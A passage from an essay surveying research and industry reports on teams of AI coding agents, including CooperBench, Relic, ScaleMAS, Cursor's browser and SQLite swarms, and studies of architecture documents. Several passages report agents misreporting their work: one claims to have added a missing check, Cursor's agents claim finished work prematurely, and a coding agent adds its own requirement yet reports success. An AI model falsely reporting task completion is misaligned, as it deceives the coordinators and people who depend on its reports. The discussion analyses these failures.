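Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination, which is agreement about where to edit, from semantic coordination, which is agreement about what to build. In one case, two agents carefully divided up the line numbers but never discussed which values their code should use. Their changes merged cleanly, but the combined code failed. In the same way, four services could agree on who writes which page of the product launch without mentioning the refund period.

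The researchers also read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, and its partner had no way to see whether it was there. The check was missing from the merged program. In the other 26%, the agents failed to tell each other something important or left a question unanswered.

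More capable models may not solve this by themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports an experiment with eight models in which helping another agent carried no penalty and every agent was instructed to help. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

### Better-organised teams

Later runs suggest that the penalty depends a good deal on how the agents share their work. In May, the benchmark's project site, CooperBench (2026), reported these results for the full set of tasks:

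| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peers sharing code through Git | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Team with a lead agent, a task list and a shared scratchpad | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The peers were now only a little worse than one agent, and the team with a lead agent was a little better. The team would still be ahead if all 16 of its missing tasks had failed, since 390 of 652 is about 60%. This is some evidence for a coordinator, but the team also had a shared record in its task list and scratchpad, so we can't tell from these figures how much the lead agent contributed. The team was also the slowest of the three, although people usually divide work to save time.

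*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared arrangements on 47 of the tasks, using the same model for each. A single agent passed 26. A pair using CooperBench's own peer arrangement did worse, reproducing the original penalty. A pair using the researchers' own system passed 28, two more than the single agent, but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers excluded 183 of the full benchmark's 652 tasks as broken, so success rates from runs that included those tasks are probably too low, though this would affect all the arrangements in a run.

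Their system, Relic, lets a team of agents make its own rules. If interface changes keep breaking other agents' code, an agent can propose a rule that someone must review each change against the written specification. Once the team adopts the rule, the program that runs the agents enforces it, including on any new agent that takes over as reviewer.

The main experiment covered ten software projects. In five of them, the agents built a program from a skeleton and a specification, and in the other five they repaired or extended an existing program. Each of three models worked on each project three times under each of four arrangements, for a total of 360 runs. The researchers grouped the tests for each project into contracts and counted a contract as complete only if the merged program passed every test in it.

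| Arrangement | Contracts completed | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 |
| Eight agents with peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 |
| More structured team, no rule-making | 14.1% | 4.3 |
| The same team with rule-making | 19.8% | 7.3 |

Teams did better than one agent here, the opposite of the original CooperBench result, perhaps partly because these projects were larger and needed repeated testing and merging. The single agent's individual changes passed review most often, at 86%, but it completed the fewest contracts. It also used fewer than half the tokens of the best team, so it may have done worse partly because it did less work. All four arrangements left most contracts incomplete.

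The experiment with newcomers bears more directly on whether a record can replace a lasting mind. Du and colleagues gave rules made by earlier teams to fresh agents starting on a different product. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without any rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when the system also enforced them. So agents can benefit from the experience of predecessors whose memories they don't have. The further gain from enforcement suggests that writing a decision down does not ensure that agents will follow it. The programmers of the Mars Climate Orbiter likewise did not follow a correct specification.

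Other researchers try to prevent clashes before the agents write anything. *Verifying Coordination* proposes treating this as a scheduling problem. Each job declares which code it will touch, jobs that overlap don't run at the same time, and an agent changing an interface finishes before the agents that depend on it. This works only if the declarations are accurate and the agents keep to them. *Claim Plane* (2026) uses a program with fixed rules to decide whether two agents' planned changes may go ahead together. It cites work in which dividing code among agents helped when few dependencies crossed the divisions, as one would expect from Parnas's work.

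### A searchable record without a coordinator

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, removed the coordinator altogether. In their system, ScaleMAS, no agent has a special role, assigns work or sends a message to another agent. The agents share a record and can do three things with it:

- *Publish* adds a message that states a piece of finished work, the result and the reasons, with references to any earlier messages it builds on. The system rejects a message if a reference doesn't exist or if the agent hasn't explained what it contributed.
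- *Search* returns the eight messages that best match a description of what the agent needs.
- *Visit* opens particular messages, such as those that another message refers to.

Agents can't change a published message or see who wrote it. Each search returns at most eight short messages, so the amount an agent reads doesn't grow with the size of the group. This avoids the main drawback of having everyone read everything, which Brooks encountered when his project's workbook grew five feet thick.

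The system ranks search results by adding each message's citation weight to a score for how well its text matches, where the best match scores 1. The weight starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way towards 1 each time a later message cites it. All weights also shrink by 2% at each step, so a message that is no longer cited loses half its weight in about 34 steps. Ignoring this decay, the weight is 0.3 after one citation and 0.51 after two, so a message that matches only 60% as well as the best one but has two citations would score 1.11 and rank above an uncited best match.

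The weights therefore measure how much the group has relied on a message, not whether it is right. If three agents had already built on a message giving a 30-day refund period, that message could outrank a later one correcting the period to 14 days. Citations were still a useful guide in the experiments. On web research tasks, messages that named a document containing real evidence received about twice as many citations from other agents as messages that named other documents.

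The researchers compared ScaleMAS with agents working separately, peers debating, agents reading one common text, and a group under a coordinator. ScaleMAS did best on web research, mathematical proofs, software repair and a new task the researchers created. On web research with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, ScaleMAS's success rate rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen. The debating peers' success rate stayed between 28% and 32%, while their token use rose from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question.

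The coordinator's group also lost more than half its score when each agent randomly missed a fifth of its steps, because all the results had to pass through the coordinator. Groups using ScaleMAS lost much less. A company that relies on one integrating agent would need a way to replace it quickly, which is another reason to record the agent's decisions.

Some of the ScaleMAS results are hard to apply to real work because the scoring was generous. On the web, proof and software tasks, a group passed if any one of its agents gave a correct answer. Eight agents working separately, each with a 20% chance of being right, would pass 83% of the time. The photo-editing company would also have passed if one of its four refund policies was the one it wanted. The rule was the same for every arrangement, so the comparison was fair, but no group had to choose among its agents' answers. A computer can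 check which proof is valid, but most other work needs someone with the authority to choose.

### The Contradiction Audit

The researchers' own task, the Contradiction Audit, is the closest of these experiments to the refund conflict. They cut the documentation of 16 software projects into passages of about 1,000 tokens. In each project, they had GPT-5.6 rewrite 20 passages so that each contradicted another. For example, one Kubernetes passage required a secure web address, and a rewritten passage on the same page allowed an insecure one. Four AI judges had to agree that every rewritten passage read naturally and contradicted its partner.

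In the harder version, the agents had to find the 20 contradictions among 320 passages. These form 51,040 possible pairs, too many to compare in practice. One agent running Claude Sonnet 5 found 10.6% of the contradictions, while eight agents using the shared record found 57.5% of them.

Some of this gain came from having more agents read more passages. With Qwen3.5-9B on an easier version, four agents found 10.0% of the contradictions with the shared record and 8.1% working separately. The record seemed to matter more in larger groups, where the citation weights also became important. Eight agents found 23.1% with the weights and 9.7% without them. A group of 128 found 50.9%, whereas the peers and the agents with one common text never found more than 7% at any size.

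The scoring didn't penalize false reports. Agents got credit for a contradiction if they reported any pair that included the altered passage, even with the wrong partner. An agent that reported passages 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on would have covered all 320 passages in 160 reports and scored 100% without reading any of them. Qi and colleagues don't describe any agent doing this, and ScaleMAS required every contradiction in the shared record to quote both passages exactly. But the score doesn't measure how many false reports the agents made.

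A company would care about that number because an integrator that judged all 51,040 pairs and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise about 51 false alarms for at most 20 real contradictions. Somebody would have to read all of the alerts, and people who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop reading the alerts.

The audit also ended once the agents had found a conflict, so they did not have to decide whether the secure or the insecure address was right, or change any passage to match. An agent could settle some contradictions by looking up a fact, such as whether the software accepts an insecure address, but no such fact would settle the refund conflict.

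### Tasks that needed a coherent design

In most of these experiments, somebody had settled the design before the agents started. The financial questions had correct answers and the Minecraft objects had recipes. CooperBench gave its agents existing programs and features that people had already made compatible, so the agents were in the position of the later builders at Reims. They had to work out how two features should share the same code, and some failed because they made incompatible decisions. But the tests only measured whether each feature worked. A pair of agents could pass even if their features did similar things in confusingly different ways, like Gmail's labels and categories.

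The Relic projects come closest to requiring a coherent whole, because the agents had to deliver one working program from many changes. The specification still defined what the program should do, and the contracts measured whether it did. The teams' own rules were also mostly procedural. About 87% of those that came into regular use concerned reviewing and merging changes, preparing releases, or the evidence an agent must supply. They are closer to the rules of Apollo's change board than to a set of design ideas.

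Researchers could test coherence more directly without a very large project. They could ask for a program with 20 commands and specify what each command does, but leave open how the user cancels it, how it reports a mistake and the order of its options. One agent could write all 20, or 20 agents could write one each, with or without a coordinator or a shared record. People would then learn ten commands and try to predict how the other ten behave, much as in Jackson's Dropbox survey.

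## Coding agents at work on one large codebase

Companies that sell coding agents have tried similar arrangements on much larger programs. Their reports are less rigorous than the experiments, because each company described its own product and often changed several things at once. But some of the work lasted days or weeks, long enough for an agent's early decisions to drop out of its context.

### One agent that writes

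Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes and changes code for businesses. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a post on the company's blog, Yan (2025) advised developers to use a single agent by default. He imagined asking a group of agents to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent has to make the pipes and background, and another the bird. The first misunderstands and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Another agent has to combine the two.

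Sending both subagents the original request would help with the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background could still have clashing styles because neither subagent can see what the other is drawing. Yan explained that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws the pipes in blocky pixels has in effect decided how the bird should look, without telling anyone. Brooks wanted one or two people to make all such small choices.

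Yan recommended one agent that does each step in turn and can see everything it has done. If the job no longer fits in its context, another model can compress the history into the most important decisions, though he warned this is hard to do well. He gave no measurements, but the pairs of agents in CooperBench later failed in much the same way.

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents on one task. Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that this worked best when one agent wrote the code and the others advised it. For example, a separate agent reviews each set of changes that Devin proposes. It finds an average of two bugs per set, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors or security holes.

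The reviewer did best when it started without the writer's context. Yan thinks this is partly because of context rot: models get worse as their context grows, and a writer that has worked for hours has a long context. The reviewer also has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it may question an instruction that the writer took for granted. The writer knows what the user asked for, so it decides which findings to act on.

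This resembles Brooks's surgical team, in which a copilot criticises the surgeon's ideas and the surgeon decides. But Brooks wanted the copilot to know all the code, while Cognition's reviewer is useful partly because it doesn't. A reviewer that starts from the latest changes can find a calculation that crashes, but it would have to look at the older commands to notice that a new one has a different cancel key.

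Cognition also let a small, cheap model consult a larger one when it was stuck. This worked poorly at first because the small model was bad at judging when it needed help and what to ask. It worked better when both were leading models, such as Claude and GPT, and each could take the problems it was better at.

For bigger jobs, a manager Devin coordinates other Devins. According to Yan, managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and assumed that the other agents had the same information they did. Agents did not normally pass on discoveries that other agents needed. Cognition had to work on each problem separately and had not fully solved any of them. Yan considered networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

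Cognition has not published a comparison of these arrangements, so this is its own account of what worked for its product. Its caution is still somewhat credible, because a company that sells agents' work has little reason to discourage customers from running more agents.

### Hundreds of agents and a browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried to have hundreds of agents write one program at the same time. Its main test in early 2026 was building a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how he began with a single agent, which wrote a detailed plan and then tried to carry it out. The agent lost track of what it was doing and often reported success when it was far from finished.

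He then gave all the agents equal status. Each agent looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two would claim the same task. But agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

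Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that even without the locks, agents of equal status avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for making a whole feature work. The shared file showed every agent who was doing what, but it gave none of them authority over the design.

Lin next gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor was responsible for carrying it out, workers did the tasks, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This worked better, but the slowest worker held up each round, and the agents could not easily change a plan that turned out to be wrong. He therefore let the executor plan as it went. It now had to explore the code, plan, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, edit code itself and decide when the work was finished. It began to stop at random, do the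 workers' jobs, and claim the work was finished before it was.

That executor was the closest Cursor's project came to having one agent run everything, and it did badly. A newer model might do better, but the executor seems to have failed because it had too many jobs at once, and people usually give better models larger projects.

In the arrangement that Lin kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the program, without talking to other workers, then reports what it did and any concerns or surprises to the planner that requested the task. This arrangement is much like the hierarchy of architects that Brooks proposed in 1995.

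Cursor had also used an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all the work and merged it. Lin removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The browser project peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour (a commit is a saved change to the shared code). If the integrator had spent one minute on each commit, it would have needed almost 17 hours to process that hour's commits.

Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be error-free. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the project, because many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. He accepted a small, steady number of errors and suggested a final round of repairs before any release. NASA's engineers can't tolerate errors this way, because a faulty satellite part is much harder to replace than a line of code.

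The agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines. Lin later acknowledged that the browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

### Split-brain design and the SQLite test

After rebuilding its system, Cursor tested it on SQLite, a widely used database program. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a failure he calls split-brain design, in which two planners that don't know about each other build the same concept in different ways. Suppose one planner handles database searches and another handles sorting. Both need a rule for comparing words. If one treats "Smith" and "smith" as the same name and the other doesn't, each part can pass its own tests, but a user who combines them can get a confusing result.

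Cursor dealt with this by instructing planners to make design decisions themselves instead of leaving them to the agents below, and to ensure that agents in different branches of the work don't decide the same question. This is close to Parnas's advice to hide each design decision in one module, applied to dividing work among agents.

Two planners may know about each other and still keep reversing each other's changes. To deal with this, Cursor has agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two planners record contradictory decisions, another agent reconciles the documents, and agents follow the references to find the code that has to change.

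A reminder of this kind might have helped the programmers of the Mars Climate Orbiter. But a compiler can only check that the decision a piece of code refers to exists. Code that refers to the decision "refunds within 14 days" could still allow 30 days, and someone would have to read both the code and the decision to notice.

Workers also collided when they edited the same lines. They tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own, so Cursor now has a neutral agent merge the two changes. Like the old integrator, this agent has authority over other agents' work, but it handles only collisions, so most changes don't have to wait for it. Cursor removed the one integrator that checked everything, and later divided its job among planners, reconcilers, merging agents and reviewers.

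Agents also avoided changing the program's core code, even when it needed changing. Cursor now lets an agent make such a change and leave a comment explaining why. Code that depended on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt their work.

Agents also keep a guide that every new agent reads when it starts. Cursor limits the guide's length, so the agents have to choose what to keep.

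For the test, Cursor gave its old and new systems the 835-page SQLite manual and told them to write the whole program in Rust. It withheld SQLite's source code, its tests, the program itself and internet access. It then counted how many queries each new database answered correctly in a large test suite that the agents did not know existed.

Cursor tried four combinations of models. GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the building in one, and Grok 4.5 did both in another. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned, and Cursor's own cheaper model, Composer 2.5, built. After four hours, the new system's scores ranged from 73% to 85%, and the old system's from 11% to 77%. All four runs of the new system eventually reached 100%.

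Lin reported the structure of the programs for different combinations, so the figures below come from different runs:

| Models | Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 for everything | Packages of code | 54 | 9 |
| Grok 4.5 for everything | Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Grok 4.5 for everything | Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Fable 5 plans, Composer 2.5 builds | Lines of database code | 64,305 | 9,908 |
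| Fable 5 plans, Composer 2.5 builds | Final test score | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 builds | Lines of database code | 19,013 | 4,645 |
| Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 builds | Final test score | 97% | 100% |

Cursor paused the old system's run with Grok 4.5 before the end of its second hour, while the new system ran for four hours, so a full run of the old system might have shown an even larger gap. The old run's 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL. It also made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new run, and most of them were probably wasted work.

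The runs planned by Fable 5 are more informative about coherence. Both databases answered every test query correctly, but one had about six and a half times as much code as the other. A customer who saw only the test scores could not have told them apart, though a programmer who had to change one of them probably could. Short code can also be obscure, and Lin says Cursor has not analysed the code in depth.

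These figures come from the company that sells the system. Cursor changed its instructions, design documents, conflict handling, review method and code storage program, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Lin suspects the reviews did much to keep quality up. Cursor used reviewers with different models and amounts of context because no single reviewer caught everything.

The comparison is also between two large groups of agents. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own as well, but graded those runs only informally. The code it published comes from the run in which Opus 4.8 did everything, not from any of the four combinations it measured, so outsiders can't use it to check the figures in the table.

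The costs fit Brooks's separation of architects from implementers. When Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5 built, the run cost $1,339. The planner accounted for about two-thirds of that but produced only a small share of the tokens. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the run cost $10,565. Lin concluded that only a few steps in a large project, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions, need a leading model. Cursor sells the cheaper model, so it profits if customers believe this. The score shows only that the cheaper builders could follow a plan for this product.

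### Borrowed architecture

The SQLite manual specified what the database should do, so the agents did not have to decide. By Brooks's definition, the manual was the architecture. SQLite's designers had already decided which functions to offer, what to call them and how they should behave in unusual cases.

The other famous projects had similar help. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, and C has a published standard. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, already existed in the programming language Zig when agents rewrote it in Rust. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 64 copies of a prerelease version of Fable 5 wrote over a million lines in 11 days, for about $165,000.

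| Project | Where the architecture came from | What the agents mostly had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite in Rust | The SQLite manual | The internal structure |
| Cursor's browser | Web standards | The internal structure, and which features to build first |
| Anthropic's C compiler | The definition of the C language | The internal structure |
| Bun in Rust | The existing program | How to do the same things in a different language |

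These projects therefore test whether many agents can implement a design that people already made. Brooks would have expected the agents to succeed, since IBM built System/360 in much the same way. The projects can't show whether the agents could have written a manual as coherent as SQLite's.

Yan made a related objection, that the browser and the compiler both had a simple way to verify success, which most real software lacks. A tester can check a C compiler because the language's designers have already decided what each program should do, but nobody can write such a test for a new photo-editing program until someone has decided how it should behave.

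The manual did leave the internal structure open, and designing that is a nontrivial part of the work. The planners in Cursor's old system failed to agree on an internal design, and the system produced three SQL packages. The new system's nine packages are some evidence that agents with a shared record and clear rules about who decides what can agree on one. But SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training and may have borrowed some of its internal design.

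The browser project borrowed its design from web standards, which describe thousands of features but not which ones a small browser should have. When Cursor told its agents to implement the standards, they spent time on obscure, rarely used features. Lin had assumed that the agents would keep the browser reasonably fast, but they did so only after he gave them explicit instructions and time limits. In this project, a person had to decide what to leave out, which is the central job of Brooks's architect.

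The first version of the browser could not run JavaScript, and its structure was not suited to growing into a full browser. Lin blamed his initial instructions. The agents later reorganised the program into many packages, which broke most of it, but they had it mostly working again within days. So agents can repair a bad structure if someone notices that it is bad, though the repair can cause disruption that would alarm many human teams.

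*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with new programs. It describes a July 2026 discussion among 22 developers and academics, in which participants said that agents struggle when they start with an empty project. One participant writes the first one or two features himself so that the agents have an example to follow. The sample was small and self-selected, but the participants had no product to sell.

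### What happens to a program that agents maintain

Most programmers use agents on existing programs, so researchers have examined whether the structure of those programs deteriorates. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) followed 151 open-source Java projects for 13 months each. In 74 of them, the developers began using coding agents halfway through, according to configuration files and notes attached to commits. The other 77 were similar projects that showed no sign of agents when selected.

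The researchers used software to count four "architectural smells", which are signs of a badly divided program, such as two packages that depend on each other or one package that does too many jobs. The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% in the projects that adopted agents, compared with the others, although the researchers had expected agents to make things worse.

The number of smells per line fell only because the amount of code grew by 12.8% while the number of smells hardly changed (up 1.1%, which could easily be chance). For example, a program with 300 smells in 100,000 lines has 3 per thousand lines. If it grows to 112,800 lines and still has 300 smells, it has about 2.7 per thousand, although nobody has fixed any.

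The result is mildly reassuring, since the agents added a lot of code without clearly adding structural faults. But the data are consistent with anything from an 8% fall to an 11% rise in the number of smells. The study covered only six months after adoption and only established projects, whose developers had already chosen a structure. Like propagation cost, smells measure how the parts depend on one another, not whether the design is coherent to the user.

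Problems may also appear inside the modules first. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41% and automatic warnings about the code rose by 30%. They suggest, but did not test, that agents write more complicated code within a module but respect the boundaries between modules.

Repeated changes seem to damage the structure of code more than its correctness. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark that takes agents through the complete process of fixing a software problem, the code sometimes got worse as they patched it. With the three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the code lost structural quality but still ran correctly in 85% to 98% of these cases. With a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, both structure and correctness suffered more often. So as models improve, tests that only run the code may become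 less useful for detecting damage to a design.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites another benchmark in which the structure of agents' code decayed faster than the structure of human programmers' code over long series of changes. This seems to conflict with the Java study, but programmers in real projects review and reorganise what agents write, while agents in a benchmark usually work without that help.

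### Giving agents an architecture document

If agents lose the design as they work, developers can write it down for them. Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026) tried this in three experiments on one small system, reported in *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents*. The agent's code followed the intended design substantially better when the agent had the documents. Adding an implementation plan also made the code more correct and more modular.

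The form of the document matters less for strong models. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, described one task-management program in five ways, including plain prose, diagrams and formal definitions of each part's interface. Six models each built it three times from each description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the results from 1 to 10. The average scores of its own programs differed by only 0.17 points between the best and worst formats, compared with gaps of 0.83 to 2.42 points for the weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest, built a third of the required functions from the prose and all of them from the formal definitions.

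Three attempts per format is very few, and a model that grades its own work may score it too high. The most interesting result doesn't depend on the scores. The design forbade the program's services from calling one another directly. But when someone commented on a task, the notification service had to know who was responsible for that task, and the comment service did not have this information. Every run had to deal with this gap in the architecture. In the best runs, a central component that was allowed to communicate with all the services supplied the missing name. Some of the agents that worked from prose improvised, and some broke the rule without saying so.

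A human architect would want to know about that gap, because several implementers would otherwise fill it differently. Canedo's agents had no one to ask, whereas the implementers of System/360 could telephone an architect.

Rules can also make agents perform worse. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to write the server side of web applications. Across 80 tasks, they kept the application's required functions the same but varied the number of structural requirements, such as a particular pattern of layers or way of using the database. As they added requirements, the agents passed fewer tests. Ghimire and Damian give the average fall as 27 percentage points, and Canedo gives it as 30, perhaps from a different version of the paper.

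This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to make a program coherent by writing more design rules. Each rule may be sensible, but an agent has to satisfy all of them while making the program work. The architect then has to choose between a consistent structure that works less often and working code with an arbitrary structure. Human architects face a similar choice. The effect probably depends on the model, so the same rules may cause fewer failures in newer agents.

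The same document can also affect agents very differently. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that one rules file lowered four coding agents' pass rates on hidden tests by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode each changed by less than 2.5 points. Nearly all the loss came from the fourth agent, whose pass rate fell by about a third. It had added a requirement of its own and still reported success, so a coordinator that relied on its report would have accepted the work.

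Documents can also be wrong. Ghimire and Damian examined the instruction files that developers write for agents in 3,346 open-source projects. These files tell an agent, at the start of every session, where things are in the program and which parts may use which others. The researchers estimated that only 2.2% of 41,090 statements about file and folder locations were real errors. The rules about dependencies were much less reliable. Of the 184 that the researchers could check, 33 (18%) were already false when they were written, usually because older code broke them, and nearly all of those stayed false.

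The developers had described the structure they wanted. A colleague might learn from a conversation that this structure was a goal, but an agent finds a rule in one place and code that breaks it in another, and has to guess which to follow. Peter Naur, the editor of the ALGOL 60 report, argued in 1985 that much of what programmers know about a system stays in their heads. An agent starts every session without that knowledge, so a goal that looks like a fact can mislead it each time.

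Commits made with an agent's help broke a rule 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for other commits. The researchers found only 14 breaks across all 7,480 commits, so the difference could be chance.

A program that checks the rules would avoid some of this, because it would fail at once on a rule that the existing code already breaks. It also seems to help agents more than text alone. Canedo cites an experiment in which agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when they could run design checks as they worked, and 43.8% with only a written description. The newcomers in the Relic experiment also benefited from enforcement.

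Agents could also do the tedious work of keeping the documents up to date. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) tried this at a large industrial company, where an agent drafted design documents and a person had to approve each one. The template required the agent to give at least one alternative to every decision and the reason for rejecting it, which a later agent would need to know before changing the decision. The drafts scored a median of 19 points higher out of 100 than the human documents they replaced, and their quality varied much less.

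The scores covered matters such as completeness and consistent naming, but not whether the design was sound. Of 13 employees who tried the system, 11 said they would reject a document that no person had reviewed. One warned that a polished draft might tempt reviewers to skip the review.
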